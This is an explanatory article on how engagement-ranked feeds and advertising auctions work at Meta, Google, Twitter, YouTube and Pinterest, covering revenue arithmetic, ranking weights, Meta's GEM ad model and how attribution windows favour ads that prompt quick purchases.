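# Engagement-optimised feeds and advertising: the incentive to prompt action, and the evidence on users

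## What platforms mean by engagement, and how advertising pays for it

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube are free for most users because advertisers pay to reach them while they scroll and watch. Each service holds far more material than anyone could look at, so software chooses what each person sees and in what order. An engagement-optimised feed is one in which the company tunes that software to draw responses (clicks, minutes of viewing, comments, return visits). The company also uses much the same records of these responses to decide which ads to show each person.

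Long before the internet, newspapers and commercial broadcasters sold advertisers access to their audiences in bulk, based on circulation figures and sample surveys. A platform can track what each person does, predict what they will do next, and arrange the posts and ads they see accordingly.

Discussions of this trade usually start with Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist. In his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, Simon pointed out that information uses up its recipients' attention, so a world with plenty of information will be short of attention. The phrase "attention economy" grew out of this point, because people compete for scarce attention and put a price on it. Simon was mostly worried about organisations producing more reports than their members could read, and argued that a good information system should save attention by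 taking in more information than it gives out. A feed partly does this by sifting thousands of posts down to a few dozen, but a company that sells ads against viewing time also has a reason to fill the time this saves.

### One opening of a feed

When someone opens Instagram, the platform's software gathers candidate posts before the first one appears, usually in under a second. These include recent posts from accounts the person follows and posts by strangers that people with similar habits have watched or liked. There may be thousands, and a quick filter removes most of them.

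A ranking model, trained by machine learning, then predicts how the user will respond to each remaining post. It might estimate a 9% chance that the user likes a cousin's holiday photographs and a 1% chance that they comment. For a stranger's cooking video, it might estimate only a 2% chance of a like but a good chance that the user watches to the end. The software combines these predictions into one score per post, giving some responses more weight than others, and sorts the posts by score. It then applies a few further rules, such as one that stops a single account from filling the screen.

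Some slots in the sequence are for ads. To fill each one, the platform runs an instant auction among advertisers that takes into account both the size of each bid and the user's predicted response. As the user scrolls, the platform records actions such as pausing over a picture, tapping on another, or abandoning a video after two seconds. It uses these records in later rounds of training. Later predictions therefore depend partly on what earlier rankings showed the user, and the platform learns much less about posts it never showed.

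An engagement-ranked feed orders posts mainly by predicted engagement. Researchers usually compare it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and needs no predictions. Many real feeds fall between the two, because platforms also draw on user surveys, quality ratings and rules against certain material.

Engagement means recorded behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments, shares and return visits. The basic measure counts a furious comment the same as a grateful one, and twenty minutes of viewing the same whether the viewer enjoyed it or later regretted it. A company can try to tell these cases apart with extra signals.

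The word "engagement" also covers responses to ads. Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, reports a figure for "paid clicks" to US regulators every quarter. It says these clicks "represent engagement by users" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11% over nine months*). It defines cost per click as the average amount it charges advertisers for each such engagement, so an ad click on Google's own services is both user behaviour and a unit of sale.

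### The revenue arithmetic

A simple product gives the advertising income of a feed:

revenue = users × time per user × ads per unit of time × price per ad

A hypothetical app has one million daily users, who each spend 30 minutes a day on it and see one ad every two minutes. It shows 15 million ads a day and, at half a cent per ad, earns $75,000. If better ranking of posts adds three minutes to the average user's daily time on the app and nothing else changes, daily revenue rises to $82,500. It rises by the same amount if better ad selection instead raises the average price per ad by 10%. Better prediction can therefore increase revenue both by lengthening visits and by making each ad worth more to the advertiser.

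In practice the terms affect each other. Showing more ads may drive people away, which reduces the time spent on the platform, and a glut of ad space may lower the price. Many advertisers pay per click or per sale rather than per showing, and in those cases "price per ad" is an average that the company calculates afterwards.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, publishes enough to fill in part of the formula. Its results for the second quarter of 2026 give the number of users, the number of ads shown and the average price per ad (Meta, 2026). The third-quarter user count below comes from an Associated Press story, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), and the third-quarter ad figures come from *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (EconoTimes, 2026).

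| Meta, change on a year earlier | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users across its apps | +3% | +3% |
| Ads shown | +14% | +10% |
| Ads shown per daily user (calculated) | +11% | +7% |
| Average price per ad | +12% | +14% |

The calculated row is rough, partly because Meta's second-quarter user count is an average for June alone, but it is clear enough to show that growth in the number of users explains little of the recent rise in income. Most of the rise came from showing each person more ads and charging more for each one. In the third quarter, Meta showed 10% more ads at a 14% higher price, which together would raise advertising revenue by about 25%, close to the 26% growth it reported.

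A count of ads cannot separate the two middle terms of the formula, because seven per cent more ads per user could mean longer visits, more ads per minute, or ads in parts of the apps that used to have none. The reasons for the price rise are even less clear. Meta said AI-powered recommendations and ad systems had helped both engagement and income, but according to EconoTimes it did not specify how much of the increase came from them.

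Meta took in $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, 97.6% of its total revenue of $64.60 billion. With 3.64 billion daily users, that is about $17 per user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day. At this scale, a 1% rise in the average price of an ad would bring in about $630 million more a quarter, which helps explain why a company would put great effort into slightly better predictions.

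Alphabet depends less on advertising. *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3* (Keys, 2026) reports that Google advertising brought in $82.01 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion total revenue in the same quarter, or 64.3%, down from about 72% a year earlier. Over that year, advertising revenue grew by 10.6%, while revenue from Google's cloud computing business doubled.

Search and Google's other services brought Alphabet $63.35 billion in advertising revenue, YouTube $11.21 billion, and ads that Google places on partner sites $7.46 billion. A person who types "emergency plumber" into a search box has already said what they want, so Google doesn't need to hold their attention for long before showing an ad. The formula for search revenue is simpler: clicks on ads × price per click. Rijo reports that clicks rose 8% and price per click rose 4%, which together account for the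 12% growth in search revenue. Arguments about time spent in feeds therefore apply to nearly all of Meta's income and to YouTube's, but only loosely to search, the largest part of Google's.

### Ads for awareness and ads for action

An ad's value depends on what the advertiser wants from it. A car maker may run a film about a new model, knowing that hardly anyone who watches it will buy a car this year. It hopes they will remember the name and think well of it when they do buy one. This is called brand advertising, and advertisers tend to judge it by how many people saw the ad and by surveys of how many remember it.

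A food-delivery company offering money off a first order wants a quick response, preferably an order tonight. This is direct-response advertising. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants after showing an ad, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an app installation. Online conversions are easy to count, often within hours, so an advertiser can move money from ads that produce few to ads that produce many.

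The same ad can serve as both brand and direct-response advertising, and a well-known brand probably gets more orders from the same discount than an unknown one. But Alphabet's managers still use the distinction with investors. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the third quarter of 2025, an Alphabet executive attributed the 15% growth in YouTube's advertising revenue first to direct response and then to brand advertising. This ranks their contributions to growth that quarter, but doesn't show which business is larger.

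### How to read the evidence on users

Platforms hold enormous amounts of data on behaviour, but most of it cannot show by itself what caused what. For example, Meta said that advertisers who used recommendations from its AI business assistant got nearly 5% more conversions, at the same cost per conversion, than similar businesses that did not use them. The advice may have been good, but firms that take up a new tool may also be keener or better run than firms that ignore it. Comparing similar businesses accounts only for the differences that Meta can see.

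A holdout experiment deals with this by withholding a feature from a randomly chosen group of users and comparing them with everyone else. If the groups are large, they should differ in little apart from the feature, so a later gap between them is good evidence of its effect. But people in the holdout group still have friends who use the feature, so it may affect them indirectly by changing what those friends post. And if the company measures only engagement, the experiment won't show the feature's other effects.

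Researchers often report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies among people. An effect of 0.1 SD shifts the average by a tenth of that amount, about enough to move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of 54% of it.

Researchers also have to decide which outcome to measure. Economists distinguish revealed preference, which is what people's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preference, which is what they say they want. The two conflict when someone opens an app forty times a day but says in a survey that they would like to use it half as much. Either can mislead, because behaviour may reflect habit or a well-timed notification, and survey answers may reflect what people think they ought to want. Most of the argument is about user welfare, meaning how well off users are by their own considered judgement, which cannot be measured directly.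 Some researchers ask about life satisfaction and others ask how much a person would have to be paid to give up an app for a month, and the answers need not agree.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Complaints about "the algorithm" often run together several claims that call for different evidence.

To learn how ads affect people, a researcher compares users who see them with users of the same feed who see fewer or different ads. The researcher might measure what people buy, what they pay and whether they are later glad they bought it.

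Researchers test the effect of engagement ranking separately. They keep the app and the supply of posts the same but change the order, typically by giving some people a chronological feed. Both groups still see ads and have the same friends on the service.

In studies of the whole product, researchers ask people to stop using it. Quitting Instagram removes the ranking and the ads, but it also removes messages from friends and frees up time for something else. If people feel better afterwards, the cause may have been the ranking, the sight of other people's holidays, or lost sleep, and the experiment alone can't show which. For the same reason, finding little or no improvement with a chronological feed would not prove that the app as a whole is harmless.

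The effect of advertising funding is the hardest to isolate, because it depends on what a company would have built if its users had been the ones paying. Removing the ads does not settle the question. YouTube sells an ad-free subscription, and Keys puts the combined subscribers of YouTube Music and Premium at more than 150 million, counting free trials. Premium subscribers avoid the ads, but they still use a service that Alphabet developed largely with advertising money. Subscription is also an imperfect comparison, since a company that relies on monthly fees loses revenue too when users lose interest and cancel. Researchers cannot randomly assign business models to companies the size of Meta, so they have to rely much more on economic argument and formal models than on experiments.

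## How shared prediction models rank posts and choose ads

Meta, Google, Pinterest and Twitter (now X) have all published accounts of how their ranking systems work. These engineering documents show how closely a platform's feed and its ad business are connected, though they can't show what Facebook or YouTube would have looked like without advertising. Platforms rank posts and ads with different formulas, but the predictions used in those formulas increasingly come from the same systems, particularly at Meta.

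### The post score

The single score that decides a post's place in the feed is commonly a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, such as a like, and each w is its weight. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15. (The example is invented, though Facebook once used similar weights.)

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
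|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photographs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 |
| A row about parking | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79 |

The argument about parking scores much higher than the photographs, although the user is less likely to respond to it at all. If likes and comments had equal weight, the photographs would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.09. The argument ranks first once a comment is worth more than 1.5 likes. More data can improve the probabilities, but someone at the company still has to decide how many likes a comment is worth.

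In 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code, a rare disclosure of the weights a platform uses. The documentation listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A 1% chance of a reply therefore counted as much as a 27% chance of a like. The weight for replies was high partly because replies are rare. Twitter's engineers originally set the weights so that each kind of response would contribute about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

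Some of Twitter's weights were negative. The predicted probability of a report had a weight of −369, so a 0.1% chance of a report lowered a post's score by more than a 70% chance of a like raised it. An engagement score can therefore push down posts that people object to strongly enough to press a button. It does much less about posts that people read to the end and then regret reading, unless the company finds a way to predict that regret too.

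Much of Meta's recent work on its feeds has aimed to improve predictions. On its second-quarter results call, Meta (2026) said that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, now processes every public post in Instagram's main feed and in Reels, its short-video section. The LLM labels each post by features such as topic and tone, and ranking models can use these labels. Meta also changed the Reels ranking model to draw on more of each user's history, which raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

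Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described reshares and time spent as "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". They may well be, but people also reshare posts that annoy them.

### The ad auction

An ad needs a formula that takes money into account. Meta's guide for advertisers, *About ad auctions*, gives this one:

total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user takes that action if Meta shows them the ad. Ad quality, sometimes called user value, reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational. Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate gives the advertiser's expected value from showing the ad once.

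Here are three invented advertisers competing for the same slot, all hoping for a purchase.

| Advertiser | Bid per purchase | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality adjustment | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury watches | $40 | 0.1% | 4 cents | 0 | 4 cents |
| Running shoes | $20 | 0.4% | 8 cents | 0 | 8 cents |
| Diet pills | $30 | 0.3% | 9 cents | −2 cents | 7 cents |

The shoe shop wins with the lowest bid because this user is four times as likely to buy the shoes as the watch. Without the quality adjustment, the diet pill ad would have won.

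In a textbook version of this auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, which would be 7 cents for the showing, or $17.50 per expected purchase. If the shoe shop then made an ad that raised its action rate from 0.4% to 0.5%, it could hold the same slot for the equivalent of $14 per expected purchase. Google describes a broadly similar system for search ads, in which the advertiser's bid counts alongside the expected click rate and the quality of the ad and the page it leads to.

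Prediction errors do more damage in an auction than in a feed. If a model overestimates every response to every post by the same proportion, the posts stay in the same order. But in an auction, one advertiser may bid for clicks and another for purchases. If the model overestimates only purchases, the second advertiser will win slots it shouldn't and may pay too much for them. Meta says its click and conversion predictions are so sensitive to small numerical changes that it has to take special care when using less precise arithmetic to save computing time.

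Meta's engineers judge the predictions by a measure called normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = the model's average log loss ÷ the average log loss from always predicting the overall rate

Log loss penalises a prediction more heavily the lower the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so confident wrong predictions get the largest penalties. Lower normalised entropy is better, and a value of 1 means the model does no better than predicting the average click rate every time.

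Even a perfectly accurate estimated action rate measures how likely someone is to buy after seeing the ad, not how much the ad changes that likelihood. Suppose a regular customer of the shoe shop has a 5% chance of buying if they see the ad and a 4.9% chance if they don't. A stranger has a 1% chance with the ad and 0.2% without it. At a bid of $20, the formula gives a value of $1 for showing the ad to the regular customer and 20 cents for showing it to the stranger, even though the ad raises the stranger's chance of buying by eight times as much. An advertiser can measure this difference with a holdout experiment, but not by counting conversions after ads.

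### Finding a few thousand ads among tens of millions

Meta can't run its largest models on every ad for every slot, so it narrows the choice in stages, much as it does with posts. The first-stage system, Andromeda, picks several thousand relevant ads from a pool of tens of millions, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Crushed Q2 Ad Revenue*. Search Engine Land describes Andromeda as the step that decides which ads are eligible for a user, so a high bid can't help an ad that Andromeda leaves out. Search Engine Land also says that Andromeda starts with past engagement and the ad's wording, images and format, whereas older systems started with an audience that the advertiser had defined.

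Other models then score the surviving ads more carefully. Meta used to build many of these for narrow purposes, such as predicting app installations in one part of one app. Since 2023 it has been merging them using Lattice, a common design for models that cover several purposes. On its third-quarter results call, Meta (2025) said it had cut the number of ad models by about a hundred and planned to consolidate another two hundred over the coming years. Extending Lattice to ads for apps raised conversions from those ads by nearly 3%.

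Merging probably helps because conversions are rare. A model trained on only one type of ad has few conversions to learn from, while a combined model can use a person's clicks on clothing ads to better predict their response to an ad for a shopping app. Meta also combined Andromeda's retrieval model with its early-stage ranking model. Meta reported that this increased "ads quality" on Facebook by 14%, but didn't explain on the call how it measures quality.

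Meta has since begun to use LLMs in the search for candidates. It introduced the Meta Generative Recommender in the second quarter of 2026, describing it as a way to predict the best ad for a person without scoring every ad separately. Early pilots of LLMs that model user preferences raised in-app conversions by 1% on Instagram. For the later stage, Meta (2026) described an Adaptive Ranking Model, which brings the models that score ads in real time closer to an LLM in size and complexity.

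### How GEM works

Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) is a very large foundation model for recommendation, trained on a broad record of user behaviour. Meta uses it mainly to help train the smaller models that choose ads. The company described the design in an engineering post in November 2025.

Training starts with ad content and records of how people responded to both ads and ordinary posts, which Meta calls "organic" content. If someone watches three camping videos, taps on an ad for a tent without buying it, and then reads the comments under a friend's post about a campsite, GEM can use all of this activity to estimate how they will respond to the next tent ad. Clicks and conversions make up only a small share of the billions of daily interactions between users and ads on Meta's platforms, which is one reason the rest of a person's activity is useful.

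Meta divides GEM's inputs into two groups. Sequence features record a person's actions in order, such as the run of events about camping. Non-sequence features describe the person and the ad without regard to order, and include age, location, the ad's format and a numerical summary of its images. GEM's sequences can contain thousands of events. Earlier systems first compressed this history into a short summary, which could lose important details. GEM alternates between layers that process the sequence and layers that combine it with other features, so later layers can still use the full history.

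It also has to learn which combinations of features matter. Being 25 may say little about whether someone will click on an ad for ski wax, and living in Norway may say a little more, but being 25, living in Norway and having watched skiing videos all week may say a great deal. For the non-sequence features, GEM builds on a method called a factorisation machine. In its basic form, this predicts a response as:

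prediction = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)xᵢxⱼ

Here b is a baseline, each x is a feature, and each w is that feature's own effect. The last sum runs over pairs of features. The method gives every feature a short list of numbers, v, and estimates a pair's effect by multiplying the two features' lists entry by entry and adding the results. Because it learns each list from many other pairs, it can estimate the effect of a pair that hardly ever occurs in the data. GEM stacks several layers of this kind, which lets it find more complicated combinations of features.

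The finished model has trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in lookup tables that represent users, ads and other items, and billions more for the calculations. It would be too slow and expensive to run on every candidate ad, so Meta uses several methods to transfer what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve particular apps and purposes.

One method is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's predictions as well as from what users actually did. A typical version trains the small model to reduce:

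loss = (1 − λ) × error against the user's action + λ × error against the large model's prediction

The number λ sets how much weight GEM's predictions get in the small model's training. Suppose a keen camper and someone who hates the outdoors both see the tent ad, and neither clicks. Both are recorded as "no click", but GEM might have given the camper a 3% chance of clicking and the other person 0.2%. Training on those predictions lets the small model learn about a difference that the record doesn't show. GEM's predictions can also be out of date, or fit one app better than another, so Meta adds a small component called a Student Adapter, which corrects them using the latest results before the small model learns from them.

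Meta also gives smaller models GEM's representations, the lists of numbers in which it summarises users and ads, to use as inputs. With parameter sharing, a smaller model incorporates parts of a larger one. Some of this transfer goes straight from GEM to the models that choose ads, and some goes through intermediate foundation models for particular areas. Meta says its transfer techniques together are twice as effective as standard distillation.

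According to Meta, GEM increased ad conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. AdExchanger, citing Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributes roughly the same figures to improvements in Andromeda. The two systems work on the same ads, and Meta may well have changed both at about the same time, so it's hard to know how much of the gain came from GEM.

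### The 2026 versions

In one of two updates published in August 2026, Meta reported that the computing it uses to train GEM had grown fourfold in 12 months, and that it had doubled how efficiently its chips did the work. The chips still achieved only 20–25% of their theoretical maximum, partly because some users' histories are a hundred times longer than others', which makes the work hard to divide evenly.

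In the update on behaviour sequences, Meta described splitting prediction between two models. A large model processes a user's long history in advance and stores a summary of it. When the user opens the app, a faster model combines that summary with the latest activity and the details of each candidate ad. Users don't have to wait for the large model to run, so Meta can make it much bigger. The engineers found that predictions improved by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the computing power by the same factor, with no sign yet of levelling off.

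They also found that sequences mixing views, clicks and conversions produced better predictions than sequences of only one type of action. This gives Meta a reason to keep detailed records of casual viewing as well as purchases.

Meta credited this work, together with other improvements to its models, with raising conversions by 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook, and clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5%. These August figures look very much like the sum of gains that Meta had already announced. In *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (2026), Rijo recounts that Meta reported conversion gains of 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook in July 2025. In January 2026 it reported a further gain of more than 1% on Instagram and the 3.5% rise in Facebook ad clicks.

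In October, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported larger improvements in *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, of 18.9% in conversions and 12% in click-through rate, the share of ad showings that lead to a click. They said that Meta had replaced separate prediction systems for its apps and advertising goals with one central model, which predicts clicks and conversions for all of them. They also introduced a way to pass GEM's internal representations and its memory of user histories to smaller models. Combined with the existing distillation, this doubled the knowledge transferred without requiring more computation.

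Rijo points out that Meta gave no baseline or time period for the 18.9% and 12%, and didn't say whether they came from live experiments or tests on stored data. Meta listed additional conversion gains of 5.8% on Facebook, 4.1% on Instagram and 1.6% for actions outside its apps, but only for "targeted users", a group it didn't define. A large advertiser could check whether its own results improved, but it would struggle to tell how much of any change came from GEM, since its ads, its competitors and the season would have changed too.

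### Does one model rank both posts and ads?

Meta wants to use one model to rank both posts and ads, but it had not done so by the summer of 2026. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said the company ran on three giant transformers (the type of neural network behind LLMs), one each for Facebook, Instagram and ads, and was working on combining them. The post that introduced GEM the following month described a future "unified engagement model" that would rank both organic content and ads.

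By July 2026 this work was still at the research stage. Susan Li listed foundation models for both organic content and ads among Meta's longer-term efforts, and said the company had reached its first research milestone. Meta had trained a large model on recommendation data and found that it improved steadily with scale. The "single central foundation model" that Li and colleagues announced in October unifies Meta's ad predictions across its apps. It differs from the planned model because the tasks they give it do not include ranking ordinary posts.

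Meta's feeds and ads already share quite a lot without it.

| Part of Meta's system | Do ads and ordinary posts share it? |
|---|---|
| Records of behaviour | Yes. GEM trains on responses to both |
| Learned representations of users | Partly. Some of Meta's user models analyse both kinds of activity, and Meta says they improve both feeds and ads |
| Model parameters | Ad models share them widely with each other. A single model for posts and ads was still at the research stage in July 2026 |
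| Objectives | No. Ad models predict the actions that advertisers want, and post models predict responses such as reshares and viewing |
| Auction | No. Ordinary posts don't carry bids |
| Final ranking | No. Meta ranks posts and ads separately, then decides where and how often to place the ads |

Of the systems Meta reports using, the user models in the second row are the closest to a joint system. Meta said in July 2026 that improving these models, combined with GEM and its work on behaviour sequences, had produced 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. It gave no matching figure for the improvement to users' experience.

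Sharing data gives Meta a second reason to want people to use its feeds. More time in a feed creates more slots for ads and more data for predicting who will respond to them. In the revenue formula, an extra minute of camping videos can raise both the number of ads and the price of each one. A minute that adds no new information is worth less, though Meta's results on long and varied histories suggest that it can learn something from most minutes.

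But sharing data, or even parameters, doesn't by itself add advertising revenue to the post score. One model can predict both reshares and purchases, and the company can use only the reshare prediction to rank posts. A unified model would make it easier to trade one off against the other, because its predictions would be more directly comparable. Whether Meta made that trade-off would still depend on the objective it chose.

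### How YouTube and Pinterest do it

YouTube's engineers wrote about the choice of objective ten years ago. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Covington, Adams and Sargin explained that ranking videos by the chance of a click tends to promote deceptive ones that people click on and soon abandon. They trained their model to predict watch time instead. To do this, they weighted each video that a user had clicked on by how long the user watched it, and gave each unclicked video a weight of 1. The odds that the model learns are then roughly:

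odds = total watch time ÷ number of unclicked showings

Suppose YouTube shows a cooking lesson 1,000 times, and 20 people click on it and watch for an average of 300 seconds. The odds are 6,000 seconds of viewing divided by 980 showings without a click, or 6.1, close to the true average of 6 seconds of viewing per showing. A video with a misleading title might get 60 clicks from 1,000 showings but only 30 seconds of viewing per click, which gives 1,800 ÷ 940, or 1.9. It scores well below the cooking lesson despite getting three times as many clicks.

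Watch time still counts viewing that users regret as much as any other viewing. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao and colleagues at Google, 2019) describes a later system that predicts several kinds of engagement, such as clicks and viewing, and several signs of satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. The predictions share some of the model's internal parts, and the model learns how much each prediction should draw on each part. The system then combines the predictions by weighted multiplication, whereas the post score above uses a sum. Engineers tune the weights by hand.

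When YouTube's engineers tested changes on live users, they measured how long users spent watching recommended videos and how they rated videos in surveys. This is better evidence about users than Meta offers for GEM, because some of it comes from asking them. But rating a video is very different from making a considered judgement about an evening on YouTube. The paper also doesn't show how YouTube chooses ads, because it describes a system for recommending videos.

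Pinterest, where people collect images and ideas, is a closer example of sharing between posts and ads. In 2022, Pancha and colleagues described PinnerFormer, a model that turns a user's recent actions into a list of numbers representing their interests. Pinterest tested the same representation in its home feed and in its ad ranking. As at Meta, the shared part describes the user, and separate models use that description.

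Most sequence models learn to predict the next action, but Pinterest trained PinnerFormer to predict which items a user would engage with over the following two weeks. Engagement included actions such as saving an image or looking at it closely for more than ten seconds. The longer period reduces the influence of a passing mood and shows that a recommendation model needn't be trained to predict the next click. But the model still predicts engagement, and a company could use the same method to predict two weeks of purchases.

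### What the reported gains leave out

Suppose one in every 1,000 ads on Instagram leads to a purchase. A 5% increase in conversions would then mean one more purchase for every 20,000 ads. If that purchase were a tent, Meta's figure would rise by the same amount whether the buyer had wanted it for months and found it at a good price, or bought it on impulse and never used it. The figure would also rise by that amount if the buyer had been about to buy the tent anyway but had seen the ad within the attribution window, the period in which Meta credits a purchase to an ad.

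The benefit to advertisers is easier to trace. If they spend the same amount and get 5% more conversions, each conversion costs them about 4.8% less. That makes it worth bidding more, so part of the saving goes to Meta as advertisers compete in the auction. Susan Li gave better ad performance as one reason for the 12% rise in the average price per ad in the second quarter of 2026, along with a stronger economy and favourable exchange rates. Users might benefit too, if cheaper advertising leads to lower prices or helps them discover small businesses they like, but a conversion rate doesn't measure either.

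Normalised entropy also does not measure whether people were glad of what they saw. A model's score improves when it correctly predicts that someone will tap on an ad for a payday loan at two in the morning, just as it does when it correctly predicts a tap on an ad for a birthday present.

Instagram's "Your Algo" page lets users describe in ordinary language what they would like to see, and Facebook has a similar tool called "Shape Your Feed". Meta reported early results of over 80% retention among people who engaged with the Facebook tool, but didn't say whether they kept using the tool or just kept coming back to Facebook. Those people had chosen to try it, so they may already have been unusually committed users.

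## Why advertising rewards prompt action more than reflection

Advertisers usually pay to change what people do, but a platform can learn only from the changes it records. It can easily link a purchase to an ad the buyer tapped ten minutes earlier. If the buyer spends three weeks reading reviews first, the link is much harder to make, and the platform may record the ad as a failure. A model trained on these records will tend to favour ads that get quick responses, and to show them at moments when people respond quickly, even if nobody at the platform or the advertiser prefers impulsive customers.

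Suppose two furniture shops each show an ad to 1,000 people. Ad X offers 20% off until midnight, and 2 people buy a sofa that day. Ad Y explains how the shop builds its sofas and invites people to compare them with others, and 4 people buy one after doing so for three weeks. All six buyers clicked the ad when they saw it. With a seven-day attribution window, the platform credits Ad X with two purchases and Ad Y with none.

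If each shop bids $20 per purchase, the auction formula values a showing of Ad X at 4 cents. Ad Y's value falls towards zero as the model learns from the results, although it would be 8 cents if the record were complete. The shop behind Ad Y may well conclude that its ad doesn't work and try a midnight discount too.

The platform also loses money here because it undervalues the better ad, so both companies have a reason to fix the mistake. The argument's strength depends largely on how well they can fix it.

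### What Meta and Google count

Meta's *Ad Account Adsets*, a guide for developers, lists more than thirty goals that an advertiser can choose for its ads. Most are actions, such as clicking a link, installing an app, filling in a form or buying something on the advertiser's website. The advertiser chooses separately what it pays for, so it can ask Meta to find people likely to buy but pay each time Meta shows the ad. Meta's income then still depends on purchases, through the auction, even though the advertiser doesn't pay per purchase.

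These default windows for ads aimed at website conversions come from Jon Loomer's *How Meta Ads Attribution Works in 2026* (2026) and Google's *About conversion windows*.

| What the person did with the ad | Meta | Google Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 7 days | 30 days |
| Engaged with it without clicking through | 1 day | 3 days (video ads) |
| Only had it on screen | 1 day | 1 day |

The windows affect both the advertiser's reports and which ads people see. Jon Loomer, who advises advertisers, says Meta learns from conversions within the chosen window and looks for people likely to convert in that time. Google says its automated bidding also optimises for the window the advertiser picks.

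Google's default would credit Ad Y with all four sofas, since the buyers clicked and then bought within 30 days. Advertisers can extend that window to up to 90 days for some conversions. On Meta, advertisers setting up this kind of campaign can choose only a one-day or seven-day window after a click. They can still look up conversions within 28 days of a click, but can't tell Meta to aim for them. If the four buyers had seen Ad Y without clicking, it would get no credit for the sales under either company's default.

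Meta's default attribution window used to be 28 days after a click. Meta cut it to seven in 2021, when Apple began requiring apps to ask users' permission to track them, so the change was at least partly due to limits on data. In January 2026 Meta also stopped sending advertisers' software data on conversions within 7 or 28 days of an ad view without a click, as Cutlip (2025) had announced in *Ads Insights API Metric Availability Updates*. Google has since become more flexible. PPC Land's *Google Analytics drops the fixed 3-day engaged-view conversion window* (2026) reports that businesses using Google Analytics can now choose any window from 1 to 30 days after an engaged video view.

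Short windows are useful because they count fewer sales that would have happened without the ad. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people would buy a sofa from each shop in a typical month without seeing an ad. If the platform credited Ad Y with every purchase in the 28 days after a view, it would count about 13 sales per 1,000 viewers, of which the ad caused 4. A one-day window would credit Ad X with about 2.3 sales, of which the ad caused 2. Longer windows, however, capture more of an ad's delayed effect.

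In March 2026 Meta stopped counting likes, shares and saves as clicks and now counts only clicks on links, according to PPC Land's *Meta rewrites click attribution rules finally aligning with Google Analytics* (2026). Conversions that follow a like or a share now go into the "engaged" row of the table. So do conversions after someone watches at least five seconds of a video ad, down from ten. Meta justified the shorter time by saying that 46% of online purchases from Reels ads "happen within the first 2 seconds of attention". Meta presumably meant that the buyers had watched for no more than two seconds, since hardly anyone could complete a purchase that fast.

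Advertising specialists disagree about whether this change will affect which ads people see. PPC Land expects it to alter the records that Meta's software learns from. An advertising executive quoted in Digiday's *Meta’s measurement and attribution updates are welcomed, but not ground-breaking* says it changes only how the results are labelled.

### How advertisers recover slow effects

An advertiser who wants people to remember a brand doesn't have to pay for actions. The goals Meta offers advertisers include reach, which means showing the ad to as many different people as possible, and ad recall, which means showing it to people likely to remember it. These campaigns are an exception to the argument that advertising rewards prompt action, and a car maker would be wrong to judge its ads by same-day sales. But reach doesn't show whether an ad changed anyone's mind, and Meta's estimate of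 recall covers only the two days after someone sees the ad.

A business whose customers take a long time to buy can also aim for an earlier action. The shop behind Ad Y could ask Meta to find people who will put a sofa in their online basket or leave an email address. This would help if the same people go on to buy three weeks later, but the shop would again be aiming for something people do quickly. Meta also offers some slower measures, including whether people are still using an app after seven days and an advertiser's own estimate of a customer's lifetime value.

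The best way to measure slow effects is a lift test, a holdout experiment on an ad. Meta sells a lift test called Conversion Lift and, according to PPC Land, describes such experiments as "the gold standard in measurement". A lift test doesn't need to connect each purchase with a particular ad, so it can detect sales to people who thought for three weeks and then bought in a shop, provided the advertiser records those sales and waits long enough.

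Slow effects are harder to detect because ordinary purchases over a month add a lot of noise. Ad X raises same-day sofa purchases from about 0.3 per 1,000 people to 2.3, while Ad Y raises purchases over a month from 10 per 1,000 to 14. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a test of Ad X needs roughly 5,000 people in each group. A test of Ad Y needs nearly 12,000, even though the ad leads to twice as many extra sales. Small shops may never show an ad to that many people.

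Engineers can also build the delay into the prediction. Olivier Chapelle, then at the advertising company Criteo, proposed a simple way to do this in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014):

chance of no purchase t days after a click = (1 − p) + p × e^(−t/d)

Here p is the chance that the person ever buys, and d is the average delay in days. Suppose 10% of the people who click on an ad eventually buy, after an average of 21 days. After a week, only 2.8% will have bought. A simple model would count everyone else as never buying, but Chapelle's model allows for later purchases and can still estimate the full 10%. It has to learn the usual delay from past purchases. If a company keeps no record of purchases after the seventh day, the model has to extrapolate how many came later.

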